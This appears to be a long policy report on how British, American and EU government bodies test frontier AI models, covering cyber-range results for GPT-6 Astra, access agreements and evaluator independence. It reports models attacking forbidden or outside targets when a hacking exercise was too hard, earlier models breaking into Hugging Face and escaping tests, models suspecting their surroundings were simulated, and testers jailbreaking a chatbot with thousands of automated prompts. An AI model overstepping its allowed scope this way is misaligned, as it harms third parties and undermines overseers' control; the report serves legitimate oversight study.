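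Irregular, the private tester, got a more mixed result. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a sharp improvement over OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. This does not contradict OpenAI's results, since the targets were different and OpenAI had let Astra run up to 64 helper agents at once. But it left some doubt about how well Astra could attack the best-defended systems.

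AISI's test addressed that doubt three months later. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company doing sensitive research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the American security company SpecterOps helped build it and that the National Cyber Security Centre helped review its defences. Unlike in earlier tests, AISI did not plant a way in. It told the models to take control of the research systems and gave them no hints.

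GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12, at a median cost of $168. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

| Tester | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Exploit software like that in its own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
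| OpenAI | Work out how programs function without their source code | 69% | 99% |
| Irregular | Find and exploit flaws in real products | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Irregular | Carry out long simulated attacks | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| AISI | Take over Zero Energy | None | 11 of 11 |

The system card had already shown that Astra was much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI added evidence about a different kind of target. OpenAI's two experiments mainly concerned the first route to a Critical rating, which is finding unknown flaws in individual products. AISI's Zero Energy simulation was closer to the second, which is planning a whole attack on a defended organisation. The models formed theories about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports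 that AISI considered this behaviour support for OpenAI's rating of both models.

The support is weaker than the perfect scores suggest because AISI had configured part of the network wrongly. The models could reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first, although they still had no login details. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's admission that the models began from "a position of assumed compromise". OpenAI's second route to a Critical rating requires an attack from start to finish, and the models did not have to carry out the initial break-in. The mistake probably does not explain the gap between the models, however, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same network.

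Other conditions made the attack easier. AISI tested the models with their safeguards off. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security team to respond to alarms, and AISI had switched off one of the standard Windows protections because it did not work well in the simulation. The software also lacked the latest security updates. The network was small and used no cloud services, unlike most real company networks. But AISI thought that better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' results.

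The National Cyber Security Centre published advice alongside AISI's results. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks without human help. He told organisations to review any risk assessment made in 2025 or earlier. AISI's confirmation was therefore useful to defenders, but it came too late to affect the release of GPT-6 Astra, which had been on sale for almost three months.

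AISI had also tested Astra's behaviour before the launch, and its result was less reassuring than OpenAI's. Both tested whether Astra would stay within its limits when a hacking exercise was too hard, because OpenAI's earlier models had broken into Hugging Face during such an exercise. OpenAI placed tempting but forbidden targets next to some very difficult tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked those targets in 55% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did.

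AISI simulated a difficult exercise in which someone seemed to have left the internet connected by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs.

The two results are compatible because the tests gave Astra different opportunities to stray outside its task. AISI showed that Astra still did so when the instructions were vague, and that clearer instructions almost stopped it. Someone who had seen only OpenAI's result might have concluded that Astra no longer strayed at all. Anyone who runs hacking tests can apply AISI's finding for free.

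AISI was cautious about predicting what Astra would do outside a simulation, because the model often suspected that its surroundings were fake. The result would be much less worrying if Astra attacked only when that suspicion was correct. But AISI noted that other companies' models had caused real incidents after wrongly dismissing parts of their surroundings as simulated.

OpenAI included AISI's findings in the system card and went ahead with the release. Six days later, it updated the card to warn that finding no failures in its own tests did not prove Astra would be reliable elsewhere.

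### Who wrote the accounts, and what is missing?

The developers wrote the detailed accounts of the 2025 findings. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) are short notes that refer readers to the companies' posts. A company can choose which flaws to include in its post, and neither company described one that it had decided not to fix. A company also has a reason to praise the testers, because a thorough government test makes its product look safer.

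AISI wrote the accounts of Mythos Preview and Zero Energy itself, but it too has an interest in dramatic results, because it depends on public money. However, it published a long list of caveats about Zero Energy, including its own mistake, which makes the rest of that account easier to believe.

Unreported tests that find nothing leave a bigger gap in the evidence. A government team that spends a month on a model without finding a new flaw has little to announce. The public has read about only a few of CAISI's 40 or more evaluations, and those examples might look much the same whether CAISI found new flaws in four evaluations or in 30.

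The Astra system card is a partial exception. OpenAI reported that the four private firms had found no jailbreak serious enough to meet its criteria, and that AISI had found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research. But developers have good reason to publish results that make their products look safe, so taxpayers cannot tell from these results how often AISI's work is wasted.

Nobody knows what the developers would have found alone. When AISI finds a weakness in a prototype, the developer's own staff might have found it later, before release. CAISI's discovery of flaws in ChatGPT Agent is stronger evidence that government tests find what developers miss, because the product was already on sale. But a user or a paid researcher might have reported the flaws a few weeks later, in which case CAISI's contribution was those weeks of protection.

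Developers and governments could measure how much their findings overlap with fairly little effort. Each team would keep a private list of the flaws it found, with dates, and the teams would compare lists after the test. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

Suppose the developer lists 40 flaws, the government lists 20, and 16 are on both lists. The developer found 16 of the government's 20, which suggests that it catches about 80% of all flaws and that there are about 50 in total. Together the teams found 44, including four that only the government found, so about six remain undiscovered. The true remainder is probably higher, since flaws that are hard for both teams to find are likely missing from both lists. The two sides could publish these totals without revealing how any attack works, and the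 figure of four would directly measure what the government's test added.

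## How do governments get access to unreleased models?

AISI found weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards in 2025 because OpenAI let it attack a prototype and read internal policies. If OpenAI had refused, AISI would have had to wait for the launch and test what any customer could buy. A government evaluator's results depend on its skill, but also on what the developer or the law lets it see and how early.

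### Levels of access

| What the developer provides | What a tester can learn | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | What an ordinary customer can get the model to do | Whether a refusal hides an ability |
| A version without safeguards | What the model is able to do | How hard the safeguards are to evade |
| The right to retrain the model | What it could do after someone modified it | Why it behaves as it does |
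| Its internals | Some of the reasons for its behaviour | How the developer made it |
| Documents and staff | How the developer trained and tested it, and why | Whether the account is complete |

Testers usually reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send prompts and collect answers. Suppose the public version of a model answers only 5 of 100 questions about growing a dangerous virus, while a version without safeguards answers 70. These results show that the model can answer most of the questions and that its safeguards block most of those answers. A government needs access to both versions to learn both facts.

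Someone who steals a model's weights, or downloads open ones, can train the model on new examples until it stops refusing or gets better at a particular task. A tester who is allowed to retrain the model can measure how much difference this makes. Retraining on correct answers may also bring out an ability that a model deliberately holds back when it detects signs of a test.

A model's internals are its weights and the calculations it makes as it runs. They help testers search for a backdoor, because a tester who can only send prompts has to guess the secret signal that triggers it. But methods for interpreting these calculations are still unreliable, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

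Some things are easier to check with the developer's records, such as whether a test's questions were in the model's training data. The Ada Lovelace Institute complained in *Safety first?* (2024) that governments usually got only API access and could not examine that data. AISI and CAISI have since had much more access, including to design documents and the live scores from Anthropic's filters.

A developer's staff can explain decisions as well as facts. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that a developer has to decide what "safe" means, which results count as conclusive and when to stop testing. Developers don't have to disclose that these were choices. A tester with all the model's weights might still not know that the developer stopped a worrying test early.

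Developers can grant these kinds of access in any order. For instance, METR's staff at Anthropic have access much like an employee's, but NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they can't see the model's architecture.

### How early, and for how long

Early access gives a developer more time to fix what the tester finds, but the model may change before release. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that even small changes can override a product's safety features, so a good result for one version may not apply to the version people use. Changes can also make a model safer. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini* reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on its Zero Energy network, and that OpenAI said it had released the model with stricter safeguards.

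The time a test takes depends partly on how much computing capacity the developer provides. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours to take over Zero Energy, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. Twelve runs of that length would take more than two and a half days if AISI ran them one after another, but just over five hours if it ran them all at once. A developer that limits how many prompts a tester can send in effect shortens the period of access.

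Even a generous access period is too short to build a difficult test from scratch. AISI could test a new model on Zero Energy only because it had started building the network months before the model arrived. Testers with a few weeks of access have to spend most of that time running existing tests.

### Voluntary agreements

Britain got its first promises of early access around the time of the AI summit it hosted in November 2023, when Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic committed to let AISI test their latest models before release. Six months later, the Ada Lovelace Institute cited reports that three of the four leading developers had failed to provide this access. AISI's access improved considerably after that, although no law required it.

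The American agreements began with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. In May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios that the two original partnerships continue under updated memoranda of understanding (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). NIST said that CAISI had renegotiated them to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan, so the terms can change when government policy changes, as well as when a company changes its mind.

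The agreements cover tests before and after release, joint research and information sharing. Since other agencies can join the tests, a developer dealing with CAISI may also be giving the security services access to its model. NIST's announcement mentions no minimum period of access and no penalty for a company that withholds a model.

### A threshold set by the state

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is also formally voluntary, but it lets the government decide which models get special treatment. A participating developer first asks the government to assess its model. Officials then measure the model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark. If the model scores high enough, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency, designates it a "covered frontier model". The developer gives the government access for up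 to 30 days and can then release the model to other trusted partners.

The 30 days are a maximum, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the government gets no authority to block a launch. The period ends before release to trusted partners, according to the wording quoted in Gorge News Center's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026). If a developer gives a model to selected companies a month before general release, the government could have it two months before the public does.

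The benchmark measures hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing biological viruses might never qualify. CAISI's own agreements would still allow the government to test it.

The order moved influence away from CAISI. The National Law Review explains that the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security lead the work, while NIST, CAISI's parent, is only consulted. The NSA helps set the threshold and also applies it. Developers can work with the government to choose the trusted partners, but the order contains no selection criteria, according to Mondaq. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use this role against companies they were in conflict with, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports.

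Earlier drafts of the order went further. One unsigned draft would have made the scheme mandatory, and a later one gave the government 90 days. Trump postponed a signing planned for 21 May because he disliked parts of the text. The final order rules out mandatory licensing, but the administration gave up little by agreeing to this. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing without authority from an existing law or a new one passed by Congress.

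Events later in June cast doubt on the word "voluntary". The administration revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable 5 because of security fears. Then OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's view that this should not become "the long-term default". The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both describe the result as licensing in practice, so the complaint is not just partisan.

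Neither June episode happened under the framework, however, because officials had not finished writing it. They had finished by the beginning of August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but the White House official who confirmed this gave no details. Even the leading developers had not seen the details before a briefing on 4 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies left out of the briefing might have to decide whether to join a scheme they could not read.

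The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither side had to release a review's results or even disclose that it had taken place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and had found the process "productive". In mid-October Conner still could not tell whether the framework prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which by then was a practical problem for Britain.

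### The power to demand access

The European Union can order a developer to give it access to a model. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether its developer is obeying the AI Act when the developer's documents are not enough to tell. It may also investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU, particularly after a warning from its panel of scientists. The office must first consult a board of member states, and its request must state the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing.

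Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for access to a model's API, source code and weights, and to the computers that host it. The regulation has applied since 10 August, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can also ask to inspect and change the model's state while using it, and its access can match or exceed that of the developer's employees. It may set a minimum speed for the model's responses, so that a developer can't grant access but make the model too slow to test.

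The Commission may also require the developer to turn off any logging that would record the tests. A developer that could read the test questions might train its next model on them, or work out what the regulator was worried about. If the Commission thinks it has found a breach and the danger is urgent, it can order temporary measures, such as keeping a model off the European market.

Fines for refusing access can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, which would be €600 million for a company with sales of €20 billion. A developer could still decide to pay the fine rather than give access.

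These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models on sale. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

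By early November the office had also sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the models that broke out of their tests. The companies had a legal duty to report incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that they had done so but that the Commission had still learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

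The Commission may open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. So far it has sent them only requests for information, a spokesperson said in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* on 5 December. It therefore does not appear to have used its power to demand a model. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) puts the delay at three months. The EU presumably got the model by negotiation, and much of the wait came before the new powers began.

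The AI Act may not cover unreleased models. It largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. A Commission official said the EU would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the European market. This broad reading will probably cause the first court fights over the law, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Unless the Commission wins them, its right of access, the strongest in the world, mainly covers released models.

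### Britain's autumn

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and gave it only to approved organisations in the United States. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of a House of Commons committee that no organisation outside the United States had access. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the institute had not lost all its pre-release access.

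At first it was unclear who had made the decision. British officials quoted in the press saw a protectionist shift among American technology companies. But Anthropic had said at the launch that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to give more partners access, which suggests that the government had some say.

On 24 September, two days after Anthropic and OpenAI released several new models, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier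 model "because they're American companies".

This makes some sense, because a model that can find unknown software flaws is dangerous to share before the owners of important systems have had a chance to fix them. The official's account is also compatible with AISI's early test of Astra, since OpenAI had submitted that model to the Americans too, and they may have tested it first. But going second is a serious handicap when developers release models quickly, because AISI gets no pre-deployment testing if the American review lasts until launch day.

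The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had since changed its mind. American developers could again give AISI early access without displeasing the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, but the only one he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. His announcement did not prove that access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had resumed, because the reported American request had named those two companies but not Google.

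The Zero Energy results provided better evidence in December, because OpenAI confirmed that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. At least one of the two companies was therefore sharing new models again within about two months of the White House's request.

The interruption was short, and ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. But it showed that Britain, which has no major AI developer of its own, depends on foreign companies for access. Narayan told reporters that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express. The extra £120 million that AISI received later in October can pay for staff and computers, but it does not require developers to give AISI access to their models.

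### Should access depend on goodwill?

| Basis | Can a developer refuse? | Does it cover unreleased models? | What could end the access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British and American agreements | Yes | Yes | A company's decision, or pressure from Washington |
| Executive Order 14409 | Officially, yes | Yes, if they are good enough at hacking | A new president, or a change of mind by this one |
| EU AI Act | Not without risking a fine | Disputed | A change in EU law |

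Governments can get access faster through voluntary agreements than through legislation. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024 but could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. The American institute signed its first agreements two months after the Act was adopted, and its testers had found and reported the flaws in ChatGPT Agent a year before the AI Office could demand documents. An agreement is also easier to revise than a law when testers need something new, such as live scores from a filter built after the agreement was signed.

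The main argument against relying on goodwill for access is that it can run out, which gives an evaluator that wants to see the next model a reason to soften its criticism of this one. AISI's *Trends Report*, for example, did not name the two models whose safeguards it compared. AISI may have wanted to stay on good terms with the developers, or to avoid telling criminals which model was easier to break. It has since published less flattering results for named models, so there is little sign that it routinely withholds criticism, though outsiders would find it hard to tell if it did.

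OpenAI and Anthropic both repaired flaws that CAISI and AISI found in 2025, although neither institute could have forced them to. This doesn't support the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2024 argument that testing is only meaningful if a regulator can keep a product off the market. But the repairs were in the companies' own interests and were easier than cancelling a launch. Only OpenAI had the authority to decide whether to release Astra after AISI found that it sometimes attacked outside targets. OpenAI published the finding and released the model, which may have been the right decision.

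A country could give itself the power to see a model without the power to block it. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested that Britain could require access as a condition of doing business in a market of nearly 70 million people. This might work for a model like GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI wants to sell everywhere, but it would not have worked for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering that model in Britain. American companies would also face conflicting demands if the White House told them to keep a model in the United States while British law required access. After what happened to Fable 5, they would probably obey the White House.

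The EU is a larger market and harder to ignore, but using its powers could cause a political dispute. Trump has accused it of using technology laws to target American companies. The formal investigations the EU is considering would test its willingness to enforce the Act despite that pressure.

Developers have better reasons than embarrassment to resist giving governments access, since each extra copy of a model's weights could be stolen and testers learn things that a rival would pay for. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), by the British defence think tank RUSI, includes a matrix that relates levels of access to risks. Governments may not be safe places to keep a model, as attackers using AI have recently targeted the European Commission and a British government department.

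Executive Order 14409 provides for the protection of confidential information and intellectual property, and the EU requires its outside experts to follow security protocols. The EU can also have logging switched off, which would stop the developer from seeing the Commission's questions but could also make it harder for the developer to notice a theft. One compromise is to let testers work on the developer's computers, so that the weights stay where they are, and have an independent party keep the logs.

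Compelling access could also make AISI worse at its job. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that AISI should not become a regulator, because it would lose its standing as a trusted technical body. Engineers who meet AISI's testers every week to fix a prototype might say much less if those testers could fine their employer. AISI could lose a lot as a result, since some of its most useful work with OpenAI came from those meetings.

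Parliament could avoid some of the damage by giving the power to demand models to another body, which would use it only when a developer refused to share a model and would then pass the model to AISI for testing. Developers would still know that AISI's findings might reach a regulator, but also that refusing to cooperate would not stop AISI from getting the model. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* calls for legislation in the United States because it would protect developers from sudden orders based on criteria they have never seen, and because a later president could not simply cancel it.

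Britain would find it easiest to start with models already on sale there, where it has the most leverage. A law could guarantee AISI a version of each model without safeguards and enough computing capacity to test it properly. Access before release would still depend on agreements with the developers and, for American models, on the US government's consent.

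## How independent are government evaluators?

AISI and CAISI rely on developers for early access to models and on politicians for their budgets. Either group could use that dependence to influence what the institutes examine or publish. An evaluator is independent of anyone who cannot reward or punish it for its findings, so it can be independent of OpenAI but not of the minister who controls its budget.

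### Six questions

Independence is easier to judge one power at a time.

| Question | AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The British government, though developers help to fund its grants | The American government |
| Who chooses what to test? | AISI, within limits that ministers set | The centre, under directives from the commerce secretary and the White House |
| Who can withdraw access? | Developers and, in practice, the White House | Developers |
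| Who controls publication? | Usually AISI, though ministers could intervene | White House officials, since June 2026 |
| Who can dismiss the leaders? | The government | The government, which removed a director in April 2026 |
| Where do senior staff come from? | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, GCHQ and universities | OpenAI, universities and other agencies |

Both evaluators are part of a government department, and neither has a law of its own to protect its leaders or its right to publish. In practice, the main difference is that American politicians have used their powers far more disruptively.

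### Ties to developers

Developers do not pay AISI or CAISI for tests, and neither body owns shares in a developer. They therefore lose no income if they write a harsh report, whereas a private evaluator might lose a client.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) takes some money from developers for its grants. OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project equals about a twelfth of what AISI states as its yearly funding, £66 million. OpenAI's money goes to outside researchers, so losing it would not put any testers out of work. But if AISI hopes for another contribution, it has a small reason to keep the company happy.

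Access is a bigger worry than money, because a developer that dislikes AISI's findings can stop sharing its unreleased models.

AISI also tells developers about flaws before it tells the public. A New York Times story in The Indian Express describes four AISI experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused their direct requests, so they used software to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said companies try to fix such problems and then report back. The newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot for safety reasons.

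It is sensible to wait until the developer has fixed a flaw before publishing a working attack, because publishing sooner would help criminals. But without a deadline for publication, a developer could delay bad news by fixing the flaw slowly. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often give the company a deadline, commonly 90 days, and then publish. AISI could do the same, with exceptions for anything that would help people make weapons.

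Several of the most senior testers used to work for the companies they now test. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer until this autumn, once led OpenAI's governance team. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the American centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, led work on alignment at OpenAI. Former employees may share their old colleagues' assumptions about which risks matter. Some might also own shares in their old employer, unless the rules make them sell.

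The usual argument for hiring from developers is that governments can hardly get the expertise anywhere else. Few people outside the leading developers have worked on a frontier model before its release, and someone who has built safeguards knows where they tend to be weak. A government that refused to hire such people would be more independent but would find fewer flaws. This is a strong argument for hiring senior researchers from developers, but a weaker one for staffing a whole team that way. Davies joined AISI after studying at Harvard, instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco, and many of his colleagues came from universities or the intelligence agencies. Barring evaluators from leading tests on a recent employer would keep most of the expertise and remove the clearest conflict of interest.

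Staff may also be thinking about their next job. A tester who hopes to join Anthropic has some reason not to annoy it, although finding an impressive flaw in its models might be the best way to get hired. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025 after leaving the government. This does not show she favoured the company while in office. A waiting period before such moves would reduce suspicion, but it would also make recruitment harder, since governments already pay testers less than companies do.

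### The American centre in 2026

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, lost his job as CAISI's director four days after starting. Accounts of the reason differ. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the Commerce Department's version, that it chose someone else while Burns was still in the hiring process. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, reports that the White House asked him to resign, which some officials attributed to its feud with Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a report that the White House acted after realising where he had worked.

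Burns's recent job at Anthropic was a good reason to keep him away from decisions about Anthropic and perhaps its rivals, but not to remove him altogether, especially as the department must have known about the job when it chose him. His replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

In May, White House officials told CAISI to take down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI while they finished Trump's executive order on AI security. Around a week after Trump signed the order in June, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put the order into effect. CAISI continued to test models and work with other agencies. Some officials thought Cairncross wanted more control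 over testing, and complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

OpenAI sided with CAISI, speaking to officials about preserving the centre's power and publicly calling for it to have more resources. This does not prove that CAISI was a lenient examiner, though support from a developer it examines might look suspicious. OpenAI may have preferred CAISI, which had no power over releases, to security officials who might delay them.

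Members of Congress from both parties also objected to the halt. On 26 June Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He accepted that the security agencies had an important role, but argued that developers and outside researchers benefit from the centre's findings. He also valued its public comparisons of Chinese and American models, which help businesses avoid unsafe ones.

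Fall resigned in July, after three months. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reports that the Commerce Department gave no reason. Raman took over as acting director while continuing to direct NIST, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

In August Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on a House committee that studies competition with China, asked the commerce secretary to explain the departures and the blocked reports by 1 September. He also complained that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer reported how far the models repeated propaganda, although the administration's own AI Action Plan had told CAISI to study this. His letter is less reliable on Fall, because he writes in one passage that Fall resigned and in another that the White House ousted Fall. The Commerce Department has confirmed only the resignation.

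The chain of command changed next. CNA reports that the three senior officials whom the administration planned to move in October would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier, about when Burns lost his job. On 8 November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, which ABC News carried, reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The sources were two anonymous former officials, but their account fits the October plan.

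### How much did it stop publishing?

AP also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but that claim is too broad. NIST published the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, more than six weeks after news of the halt. However, Kimi K3 is a Chinese model, and the assessment's text gave the leading American models' results mainly as averages.

The centre has also continued to publish guidance. On 16 October the centre, the NSA and CISA, the American cyber defence agency, published ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions. They advise organisations to expect agents to often find and exploit mistakes in a system's setup, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. On 24 November the centre asked for comments on draft advice about measuring uplift, the extra ability a person gains from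 using a model, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

Some results reach the public through a partner. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem's 600 chemistry questions. The models typically answered about half correctly, and the best scored roughly 67%. FedScoop reports that models often recognised that a question could have a dangerous use but answered it anyway. The public learned this from Scale, even though a Scale researcher had worked alongside CAISSI.

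The main loss has been the centre's own assessments of particular models. Unlike general guides to good testing, these are the reports most likely to embarrass a company or contradict the White House.

### Political control or more influence?

Critics of the new arrangement told AP that the White House might politicise decisions about cyberattacks and biological weapons, or soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, thought the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needed secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. None of the people AP quoted reported that officials had changed a finding.

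Others told AP that working closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because CAISI had little influence before the move. In June the government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models for almost three weeks. CAISI had apparently tested one of them days earlier, but Transformer reports that its work seems to have had little effect on the decision. It depended on a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software flaws across the government, and left CAISI out of it, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

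Britain's experience shows that an evaluator can be close to the head of government and still publish unflattering results. AISI now belongs to the Cabinet Office, and Leung advised the prime minister on AI while she was AISI's chief technology officer. In September she became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In Transformer's view, AISI's links across government help explain why it has more influence than CAISI. Yet AISI has continued to publish unflattering results, including its finding that GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked outside targets.

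Closeness to government could still cause problems in Britain. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. An alarming report from AISI would strengthen those calls, so ministers who do not want to regulate might prefer that it stay unpublished.

In Washington, Cairncross, who had helped to halt the centre's reports, is one of the two officials due to supervise its senior staff. The evidence so far therefore points to more political control. The centre may also have gained influence, since private advice could be affecting decisions that outsiders cannot see. There is no sign yet of the extra money, as AP's November report still put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year.

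### The government's own interests

Even without political interference, a government evaluator belongs to a state that promotes AI, buys it and sometimes fights AI companies in court.

In the U.S. Department of Commerce statement that created CAISI, Lutnick said the centre would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation and serve as industry's main point of contact in government. Those jobs conflict if CAISI finds a flaw that would damage an American model's sales abroad. Britain has no major developer of its own to protect, but it wants American developers to invest and has accepted their support for its new biosecurity lab.

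Buying AI systems can make a government more or less willing to find their flaws. A ministry that plans to use a chatbot in public services has good reason to want its flaws found beforehand. But once thousands of officials depend on the chatbot, a bad report means an expensive replacement and scrutiny of the decision to buy it.

The conflict is sharpest when the government is in a legal dispute with a company whose models it tests. Anthropic wanted assurances that the American military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger national security. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain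 Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

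Suppose CAISSI now tested Claude and found a hidden way for Anthropic to interfere with the model. The finding might be correct and important, but Anthropic's lawyers would ask whether the government had gone looking for evidence. If CAISSI found nothing, officials would have a reason to withhold the report from the public. In either case, the testers could do careful work and still struggle to persuade people.

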